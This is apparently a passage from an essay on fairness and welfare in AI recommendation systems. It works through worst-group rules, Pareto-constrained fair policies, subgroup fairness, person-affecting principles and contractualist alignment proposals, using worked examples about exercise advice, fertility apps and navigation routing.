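In the earlier chatbot example, ordinary preference training led the chatbot to recommend the hard exercise programme, which gave heart patients −10. Under the worst-group rule, the chatbot would recommend the gentle programme half the time and tell people to see a doctor the other half. Fit users and heart patients would then each get 0.5 on average, and busy users would get 1.

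The worst-group rule clearly protects the heart patients, but other users lose far more than the patients gain. Compared with always recommending the gentle programme, which had the best average, it gives the 100 heart patients 50 more units in total and the other 900 users 600 fewer.

Those figures require the developer to measure wellbeing, but preference data contain only comparisons. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged, so the data can't show which group is worst off. The developer has to choose a common baseline, for example by scoring the previous chatbot's answers zero for every group, and that choice partly determines whom the rule protects.

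### Fairness without waste

Another approach rules out waste first and considers equality second. A policy is on the *Pareto frontier* if no available alternative is better for one group without being worse for another. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) proposed choosing the least unfair policy on that frontier. Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, extend the method to cases where treating one thing affects people in many places. With W₁ and W₀ as the two groups' average benefits, they solve

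minimise |W₁(π) − W₀(π)| among policies on the Pareto frontier that fit the budget

In the exercise example, the policy in the first row of the table is the best one for both groups, so it is the only one on the frontier. The method therefore leaves the 0.32-unit gap between the groups unchanged.

Kim and colleagues apply it to American coal plants, where pollution from one chimney can reach people hundreds of miles away. The policy determines which of 459 plants should get a scrubber, a device that removes most of the sulphur dioxide from emissions. The researchers estimate the effect on deaths from the records of 2.2 million older people in about 35,000 postal districts, and compare the poorest quarter of districts with the rest. Nearly all the scrubbers would save lives, but the poorest quarter would benefit less.

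| Spending, as a share of the cost of fitting every plant | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% | No fair policy found |
| 12% | First fair policy, if no plant already had a scrubber |
| 30% | First fair policy that adds to the scrubbers already in place |

The fair policies narrowed the gap but saved fewer lives overall than policies that maximised total benefit, mainly because the better-off districts gained less. To give those districts as much benefit as they would get from the best total-benefit policy at 20% of the full cost, a fair policy needed a budget of at least 30% of the full cost, and the gap widened again.

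Kim and colleagues conclude that fairness costs money. The lower total seems to support this, but the failure at 10% is harder to interpret. Every budget has its own Pareto frontier, and one policy on it should have the smallest gap, so the failure may reflect how the method approximates the frontier rather than a real lack of fair policies.

The paper also says its approach follows the principle "first, do no harm", but its formal guarantee is weaker. A policy can be on the frontier and still leave a group worse off than if nobody had acted, as long as every alternative that helps this group reduces the other group's benefit. In the paper's simulation, most scrubbers helped one group and harmed the other. To protect the harmed group, the developer would have to add a constraint that its average not fall below the baseline.

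### When a group label makes predictions worse

Sometimes a group loses because the system uses its label. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose two conditions for using traits such as sex, age or HIV status in a prediction. For each group g,

error with g's own label ≤ error with no label

error with g's own label ≤ error with any other group's label

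Members of the group would get better predictions on average by withholding the trait if the first fails, and by lying about it if the second fails.

A model can break these conditions while becoming more accurate overall. Suriyakumar and colleagues used data from 1,152 people to train a model to detect sleep apnoea, in which a person repeatedly stops breathing while asleep. Adding age and sex lowered the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the rate for women over 60 from 19.3% to 21.9% and for men under 30 from 23.9% to 26.7%. These increases amount to about three extra mistakes among 123 women and one among 49 men, though the researchers saw similar effects in new data.

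An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose 25 young men and 25 old women have a disease, while 24 young women and 27 old men do not. Without age and sex labels, the best model predicts that nobody has the disease and makes 50 mistakes. With the labels, a simple model can adjust for age and for sex, but not for the combination of the two. It does best by predicting the disease in everyone except old men. That cuts the number of mistakes to 24, but the mistakes are now the 24 young women, whom the first model got right.

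In four of six clinical datasets, a standard model with simple labels violated at least one of the conditions for some group. The test allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm, and each dataset had several groups, so some of these violations may be due to chance. No way of using the labels avoided violations on every dataset. For example, training a separate model for each group worked well on some datasets but made predictions worse for HIV-positive patients over 30 on another.

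If a group does worse when the model uses group labels, the developer can simply give that group the model without them. Removing labels for everyone would be a mistake. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a diabetes model that ignores race underestimates the risk for Asian Americans and overestimates it for White Americans. A nominal threshold of 1.5% then works like a threshold of 3% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans. The developer should test whether a label helps each group, and should also check what happens to people who get the wrong prediction, because error isn't the same as welfare.

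### Groups inside groups

All these constraints concern groups, so they permit harm to people within a group. Suppose half the exercise assistant's users are men and half are women, each half includes 50 heart patients, and nobody has recorded their condition. The assistant advises everyone to exercise. Both groups have the same recommendation rate, 100%, and the same error rates. If the assistant gives each person a 10% risk of a heart condition, its scores are calibrated. Both groups gain 0.8 units on average, no policy based on the available records does better for either, and the assistant uses no group label. It therefore passes every test in this section, even though the 100 heart patients lose 10 units each.

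Constraints can also miss harm to combinations of the groups they name. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that accepts only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the system accepts half of each race and half of each sex but rejects every Black woman and every white man. Average benefits can hide the same pattern.

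| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Older | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | +1 |

In practice, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common fairness methods often satisfy a constraint for each trait separately but substantially violate it for combinations of traits.

Developers can't require equality for every possible subgroup, because the people a system gets wrong are themselves a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues instead define a large family of subgroups by rules based on recorded traits. They then have two algorithms compete. One proposes a system, the other searches for the subgroup that system treats most unequally, and the first adjusts the system to account for the result. This repeats until the second algorithm can find no serious violation. They used this method to approximately equalise false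 positive rates across every subgroup that a weighted score of 18 traits could define, while keeping the system's predictions useful.

"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering" proves that finding the worst-treated subgroup can be too hard for any efficient algorithm, although ordinary machine-learning methods often do well in practice. A search that finds no unfair treatment is reassuring but not conclusive. The paper's fairness guarantee is also weaker for small subgroups, because it limits the gap between a subgroup and the whole population multiplied by the subgroup's share of that population. If the limit is 0.01, a subgroup with 10% of the population can have a gap of up to 10 percentage points, and one with 1% can have any gap.

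Equalising rates across thousands of subgroups also creates more opportunities to level down. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed independently, is more useful for protecting welfare. It requires predictions to be approximately calibrated within each of a large collection of subgroups. If the system predicts a 3% risk of diabetes for some members of a subgroup, about 3% of those members must have it. Since testing is worthwhile above a 1.5% risk, they benefit on average from the advice to get tested. The developer can protect many overlapping subgroups this way without forcing their rates to match.

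Even this protects only the averages of subgroups that the records can define. To protect the 100 people with unrecorded heart conditions, a developer still needs better records or a cap on the possible harm rate.

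## Should an aligned system follow a person-affecting restriction?

Fairness constraints protect group averages, so a developer who wants to protect individuals needs a different kind of principle. Philosophers have for decades debated one such principle, the *person-affecting restriction*, which holds that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. It is much weaker than a ban on sacrificing people to improve a statistic, though it may sound like one.

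### What the restriction rules out

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) rejects two versions of the person-affecting restriction. On the first, an outcome cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one, and on the second, an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin calls a similar claim "the Slogan" and thinks it explains why people object to levelling down. If half a population is blind, blinding the rest would make everyone equal, but most people see nothing good in that because it would help nobody. Withholding exercise advice from 80 healthy younger people to equalise two groups' recommendation rates would also help nobody, so the restriction implies that it can't be an improvement.

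It does nothing for the 100 people with heart conditions. Advising all 1,000 people to exercise is better for 900 and worse for 100, so the restriction lets us rank the advice either above or below no advice. It also lets us decide by adding up. When the same people exist either way,

total with advice − total without advice = sum of each person's gain or loss

If nobody gains, total wellbeing can't rise, so any option with a higher total must be better for someone. Nebel (2019), in *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction*, says this is why philosophers have assumed that classical utilitarianism obeys the restriction in such cases. A developer who maximises average wellbeing already follows the restriction, but the heart patients still lose 10 units each.

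In *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, Adler (2024) builds a complete theory from the same idea. Each person has a claim in favour of whichever outcome is better for them, and we rank outcomes by weighing these claims. Adler argues that this respects the separateness of persons, and that it plausibly favours moving wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one when the total stays the same. But the 900 healthy people also have claims, and these outweigh the heart patients' claims unless the patients' claims get extra weight. In *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan*, Ramsay (2005) defends the restriction against Temkin and likewise leaves open how to weigh gains and losses.

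The restriction may be false even when the same people exist either way. Temkin imagines two afterlives. In one, saints fare better than sinners. In the other, the worst murderers fare better than the saints, but nobody is worse off than in the first. Many people think the second is worse in at least one respect.

In Nebel's counterexample, which doesn't involve desert, Cat and Dana are twins, and either could become a great philosopher or a great artist. Neither life is better than the other. Asthma would make either life slightly worse, but not worse than the other life without asthma. Suppose Cat is a philosopher, Dana is an artist, and both have asthma. It would be better if they swapped careers and neither had asthma, because swapping makes no difference from an impartial point of view and being healthy is better for both. Yet being a healthy artist isn't better for Cat than being a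 philosopher with asthma, and being a healthy philosopher isn't better for Dana than being an artist with asthma. The change is an improvement that is better for neither twin, so a careers service that followed the restriction could not prefer it.

### Three stronger rules

A developer who wants to protect the 100 heart patients could adopt one of these rules instead:

- The *Pareto rule* allows a recommendation only if it is a Pareto improvement on the baseline, leaving someone better off and nobody worse off.
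- The *prospects rule* allows it only if it improves the prospects of everyone it affects, given what the system knows about them.
- The *justifiability rule* allows it only if nobody has a stronger complaint against it than somebody else would have against the alternative.

The table applies them to the exercise advice, with no advice as the baseline. Under the justifiability rule used here, the strength of a person's complaint depends on how that person ends up.

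| | Everyone advised, conditions unrecorded | Everyone advised, conditions on record | Same, but heart patients lose only 1 unit | Only healthy people advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Pareto rule | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Allow |
| Prospects rule | Allow | Forbid | Forbid | Allow |
| Justifiability rule | Forbid | Forbid | Allow | Allow |

The prospects rule allows the advice as long as every user can expect to gain from it, but forbids it once the records show who has a heart condition. In the third column, the advice gains each healthy person 2 units and loses each heart patient 1 unit. Healthy people would have a stronger complaint if the advice were withheld than heart patients would if it were given, so the justifiability rule allows it, while the Pareto rule still forbids it.

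A system loses little by following the prospects rule when it can give different people different advice, because under the standard CATE rule it would already withhold advice from any group the advice would harm on average. The two rules conflict when everyone must get the same thing or when places are scarce. In the two-towns example, the prospects rule would forbid giving group A all the good places if the baseline were a lottery.

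The justifiability rule ignores how many people have each complaint. Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, argues that contractualists could instead add up people's claims, giving priority to the worse off, and still aim to justify their principles to each person. A developer who added up claims this way might again recommend exercise to all 1,000 people.

### Advice that affects who is born

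All of these rules go wrong when a choice affects who will exist. In one of Parfit's cases, Ruth is pregnant and can take a painless treatment that would let her child live to eighty instead of forty. Refusing it would be worse for the child. Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have a disease that kills at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will be healthy and live to eighty. The child she could conceive now would have a life worth living and could not have existed otherwise, so conceiving now would be worse for no one, yet most people think she should wait. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*.

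Suppose Clare asks a fertility app whether to conceive now or wait, and waiting would be slightly inconvenient for her. Advice to conceive now benefits Clare and makes nobody worse off, so all three stronger rules allow it. The harm rate is also zero, because the child would not exist under the baseline and so has no other life to compare with. If the app gave every woman in Clare's position the same advice, it could halve the average lifespan of their children without harming any child by this definition. Here the average is a better guide than the number of people harmed.

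Parfit describes the same problem on a larger scale. A community chooses a cheap energy policy, which causes floods and droughts that kill people centuries later. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so the people it kills would never have existed if the community had chosen a different policy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* lists several proposed solutions, including the idea that an act can wrong or harm people without leaving them worse off. Parfit replies by comparing two women. Sarah knows that any child she conceives will live to forty, and most people think she may have a child. Clare can have a child now who will live to forty, or wait and have a different child who will live longer. If Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so a wrong to the child can't explain why Clare should wait. The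 reason must be that the other child would have a longer life.

The philosopher David Boonin accepts that an act that is worse for no one can't be wrong, even if it makes things go much worse. He admits that this is hard to believe about a policy that kills tens of thousands of people for a slightly higher standard of living. He compares such choices with failing to give a small sum that would save a distant child, which most people regard as regrettable but not wrong. Parfit answers that an act is wrong if it makes things go much worse and some alternative would have been worse for nobody and had no other moral flaw. His principle applies to Clare if waiting would not make her worse off, but avoiding a bad outcome usually makes somebody worse off.

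Adler instead argues that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. On this view, the child who would live to eighty has a stronger claim than the one who would live to forty. But if we can measure wellbeing precisely, the theory also implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, a result Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion.

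The fertility app's developer doesn't have to settle any of this to advise Clare, because she will have one child either way. For such advice, the developer should drop the restriction and compare the lives of the children she could have.

### Almost any advice harms someone

The Pareto rule has a different problem when applied to the distant future. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) begin with a drive to the supermarket. The drive slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a difference of milliseconds can change which child they have. That child will grow up to cause some accidents and prevent others. Over the centuries, the trip may lead to many deaths and prevent about as many.

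These effects cancel out only if harms and benefits count equally. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a box of magic dice. Shaking the box earns you $1, but depending on the roll, it also saves a life or kills someone. Suppose the odds are even and a killing counts twice as much as a rescue. The expected result is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 lives, and a dollar doesn't make up for that. Driving to the supermarket is similar, so anyone who gives harm extra weight should apparently do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen take this absurd result as a reason to doubt the extra weight, unless we accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future.

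Software makes the effect larger. On their estimate, slightly altering about 700,000 person-days is enough to change who is conceived, so an app that reroutes a million commuters for a day has probably changed who will be born. If the baseline is giving no directions, the Pareto rule would forbid the app from giving any.

MacAskill and Mogensen object that any fixed probability cut-off for ignoring unforeseeable consequences seems too crude. If it let us ignore a certain small chance of killing one person, they argue, it would also let us ignore the same chance of killing a million.

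*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that the special constraint should cover only harm we intend or use as a means. Unintended deaths in the distant future would then count against the benefits. This avoids paralysis but gives up most of the constraint's protection. It could permit someone to run over one person on the way to rescuing five, and it would not protect the heart patients, whom the exercise assistant harms only as a side effect.

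A better reply uses the prospects rule. A trip to the supermarket is no more likely to harm any particular person than to help them, and the shopper benefits. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that people who believe in constraints on harm can't rely on this reply. They use a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which an ambulance has an AI that makes braking impossible whenever running over a pedestrian is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. If everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, the ambulance improves everyone's prospects, but they think it would still be wrong for the town to use it.

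A developer could keep the prospects rule and still reject the ambulance by applying Frick's decomposition test to the machine's decisions. Running over a pedestrian the AI has detected would fail the test, while a shopping trip would pass because nobody ever has evidence about who its victims will be. As with the trapped miner, the drawback is giving up a policy that would have improved everyone's chances of survival.

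### When every loser has a veto

The Pareto rule lets anyone who would lose from a change block it. Suppose the baseline is the clinic's tougher exercise sheet. Replacing it with the assistant's advice would make each of the 100 heart patients 10 units better off and each of the 900 healthy people 1 unit worse off, so the healthy people could block the change. If the assistant's advice had come first, the heart patients could have blocked the sheet, which means the programme already in place would stay either way.

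The result is worse when the baseline is unjust. Suppose a job site shows its best-paid vacancies only to men. If it showed those vacancies to women too, some men would miss out on jobs they would otherwise have got, so each of those men would have a veto. The justifiability rule can avoid this, because a man can't reasonably insist on keeping an advantage he should never have had. But a developer then has to decide which advantages are fair, and can't do that by counting gains and losses from the present position.

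Vetoes make more sense for people with a particular right at stake. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine that most users want a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. They suggest that copyright holders might still have a veto over this.

Another solution is to compensate the losers. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed tests on which a change can count as an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off. In the exercise example, the 900 healthy people gain 1,800 units in total. If they could transfer wellbeing, each could give up about 1.1 units, which would bring the heart patients back to zero and leave each healthy person with about 0.9. But a Kaldor-Hicks test doesn't require anyone to compensate the losers. If nobody does, the heart patients are still at −10, and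 the policy passes the test just as it does when we add up gains and losses.

Actually compensating the people who lose could turn the advice into a Pareto improvement, but only if money can make up for the loss and the developer can find out who lost. A navigation app may come close, since it can estimate how many minutes a detour added to a driver's trip and give the driver a credit for them. An exercise company could pay for the treatment of people who develop chest pains. With the drug that cures most patients and kills the rest, nobody can tell which of the dead would have recovered without it, so the manufacturer would have to pay every bereaved family, and no payment would bring back the dead. Even then, having to pay gives a company a reason to look for the people at risk before it harms them.

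Consent has to come before the harm. A user who knows that hard exercise hurts one person in ten, understands how badly, and can easily refuse may accept that risk for themselves. When a chatbot asks for consent, it can state the odds, check for symptoms and offer a gentler programme, which a sentence in the terms of service cannot do. The user's answers may also reveal a risk that the records missed.

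Many of the people a recommendation affects can't consent. A pedestrian never agreed to the navigation app's faster route, and a future child can't agree to one. The refugees in the Swiss trial did not know how the system had chosen their canton. Someone in a mental health crisis may not be able to judge the risk. If developers have trained a chatbot to win approval, a user's agreement may show only that the chatbot is persuasive. When one policy must cover a whole city, requiring everyone's consent again lets any one person veto it.

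### What the proposals for AI would compute

Several researchers want AI systems to follow principles that the people affected could agree on, instead of maximising total welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give each kind of system its own standards, suited to its role and negotiated by those with a stake in it. An assistant would follow the norms of a good assistant, and a driverless car would follow the rules of the road. The system would learn a limited set of norms and check whether its actions complied with them, instead of estimating everyone's welfare.

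Where people can't negotiate, the system would follow norms that they would hypothetically accept. If a system had little effect on others, each party could run its own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest giving more say to the people most exposed to a harm, who often know most about it, so heart patients might have a special role in judging exercise advice. But the proposal has no rule for comparing a loss of 10 units with a gain of 2, so it can't settle whether the advice is acceptable until people have negotiated an answer.

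Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, are more specific. Ideally, an AI system would work out what fully informed people would agree to. Since that takes too much time and computing power, it would choose between shortcuts, such as following an existing rule or simulating a negotiation. In one version, it picks the method m that maximises

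E(Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − cost of using m)

where each Δu is one affected person's gain over what they would get without an agreement. Multiplying gains favours sharing them. If one option gives two people 4 units each and another gives them 10 and 1, the second has the higher total, 11 against 8, but the first has the higher product, 16 against 10.

The formula gives odd results when some people lose. If all 1,000 people get the exercise advice, the product includes 100 losses of −10. The 100 minus signs cancel out, so the score is enormous and positive, but with 101 heart patients it would be negative. Economists who use this product avoid the problem by considering only agreements that leave nobody below the baseline, and Levine and colleagues similarly describe a contract as one that makes everyone better off in expectation. With that condition, the formula allows the advice when heart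 conditions are unrecorded and forbids it when they are recorded, as the prospects rule does.

A gain of zero also causes trouble because it makes the whole product zero. Advising only the 900 healthy people would then score no better than advising nobody, unless the developer left the heart patients out of the calculation. Costs are also hard to include. If each of 1,000 people expects to gain 0.8 units, the product is about 10⁻⁹⁷, which is smaller than any realistic cost. If the developer used units a tenth as large, each gain would be 8 and the product would far exceed any realistic cost. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to express their idea, and it would need to be changed before anyone used it for a large population.

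They tested the general approach by prompting four language models to reason in different ways about 240 dilemmas that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule gave the right answer. In the 120 hard ones, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved, including the person it normally protects. When prompted to follow rules, the models used little computation but did badly on the hard cases. When prompted to simulate a negotiation, they were almost always right but used the most computation. Letting them choose between the two methods gave results in between.

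The researchers wrote the answer key themselves and used simulated bargaining to decide what was right in the hard cases, so the high scores don't show that bargaining gives the best moral answers. In the hard cases, the model infers that someone would agree, which is riskier than asking, especially if a yes would help the model with its own task. These cases also don't involve harming one person to benefit others, since the owner of the file would gain too.

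*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) describes a system that compares complaints directly. The system lists each person's reasons for and against an action, links each reason to a value such as privacy, and gives the reason a weight. It discards reasons below a threshold and bases its decision on the strongest one left, regardless of how many reasons are on each side.

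In their example, a household robot knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it is talking to a person who may be the smoker's partner. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3 and the partner's interest in making informed choices has a weight of 2, so the robot keeps the secret. If the smoker had consented to disclosure, an exception would cancel the privacy argument and the robot could tell the partner.

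A system using this method, like one using Scanlon's, would withhold the exercise advice however many people stood to gain. If it had to choose between saving one person from death and saving five, it would reach no conclusion, because the strongest reasons on each side would carry equal weight. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could exaggerate their weights to win. In practice, they expect designers to set the weights or infer them from context, which gives designers much of the power that the negotiation was supposed to share out.

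Developers could also ask people to choose a principle before they know how it will affect them. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, a set of five studies with 2,508 participants. In their main game, members of a group harvested trees, some from dense fields and others from sparse ones. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should raise the group's total harvest, mainly by working in the dense fields, or help the worst-off members. Some participants knew which field they would have, while others chose without knowing, behind a "veil of ignorance".

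People behind the veil were more likely to choose helping the worst off, and they more often mentioned fairness when explaining why. Their politics and attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference. They were also more likely to stick with their choice after learning their own position.

These results are evidence against Harsanyi's assumption that people who don't know their position will choose the highest average. They are weaker evidence about harm, because the assistant only gave help, so neither principle left anyone worse off than having no assistant. Participants also had only two principles to choose from, and neither gave losers a veto. An experiment closer to this problem would offer an assistant that helped 900 people and injured 100.

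### One user or many

The case for adding up gains and losses across people is strongest when a system must divide something scarce. Some refugees will miss out however the 50 places in the better town are assigned, and a system that doesn't compare gains still has to send people somewhere. Ignoring the numbers means ignoring people who could have found work. A developer can add up within limits, such as a cap on the harm rate, a ban on pushing any known group below the baseline, vetoes for people with rights at stake, and compensation for those who lose. But someone has to choose the limits, and within them many small gains can still outweigh one person's large loss.

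The case for answering to each user is strongest when a person asks for advice about their own life. Someone who asks a health assistant whether to exercise assumes the answer is meant to be good for them. If the assistant has a diagnosis showing that exercise would harm them, and recommends it anyway because it raises the average, it misleads them. It also helps no one else, because when advice isn't scarce and doesn't affect third parties, doing the best for each person also produces the highest total benefit.

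An assistant of this kind still needs limits. Levine and colleagues think an agent should not cause severe or permanent harm to others just because its user wants it to, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it should refuse such requests. The assistant also has no way to settle a conflict between two of its own users. And if it knows almost nothing about the person asking, its reply is in effect a policy for everyone who might send the same message, so it has to weigh different people's risks after all.

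A navigation app can both advise individual drivers and distribute traffic among them. Suppose 1,000 commuters can take a main road, which always takes 60 minutes, or a shortcut, which takes 30 minutes with 500 cars on it and 60 minutes with 1,000. An app that gives each driver the fastest route will keep adding cars to the shortcut until everyone's journey takes 60 minutes. If it sends half the drivers each way, the average falls to 45 minutes and nobody's journey is longer than before, so even the Pareto rule allows it. But every morning the app directs 500 people to a road that it has calculated will be slower for them. This is justifiable to each driver only if the app rotates who gets the slower road and tells drivers what it is doing, instead of labelling the main road "your fastest route" or sending the same 500 people that way every day.
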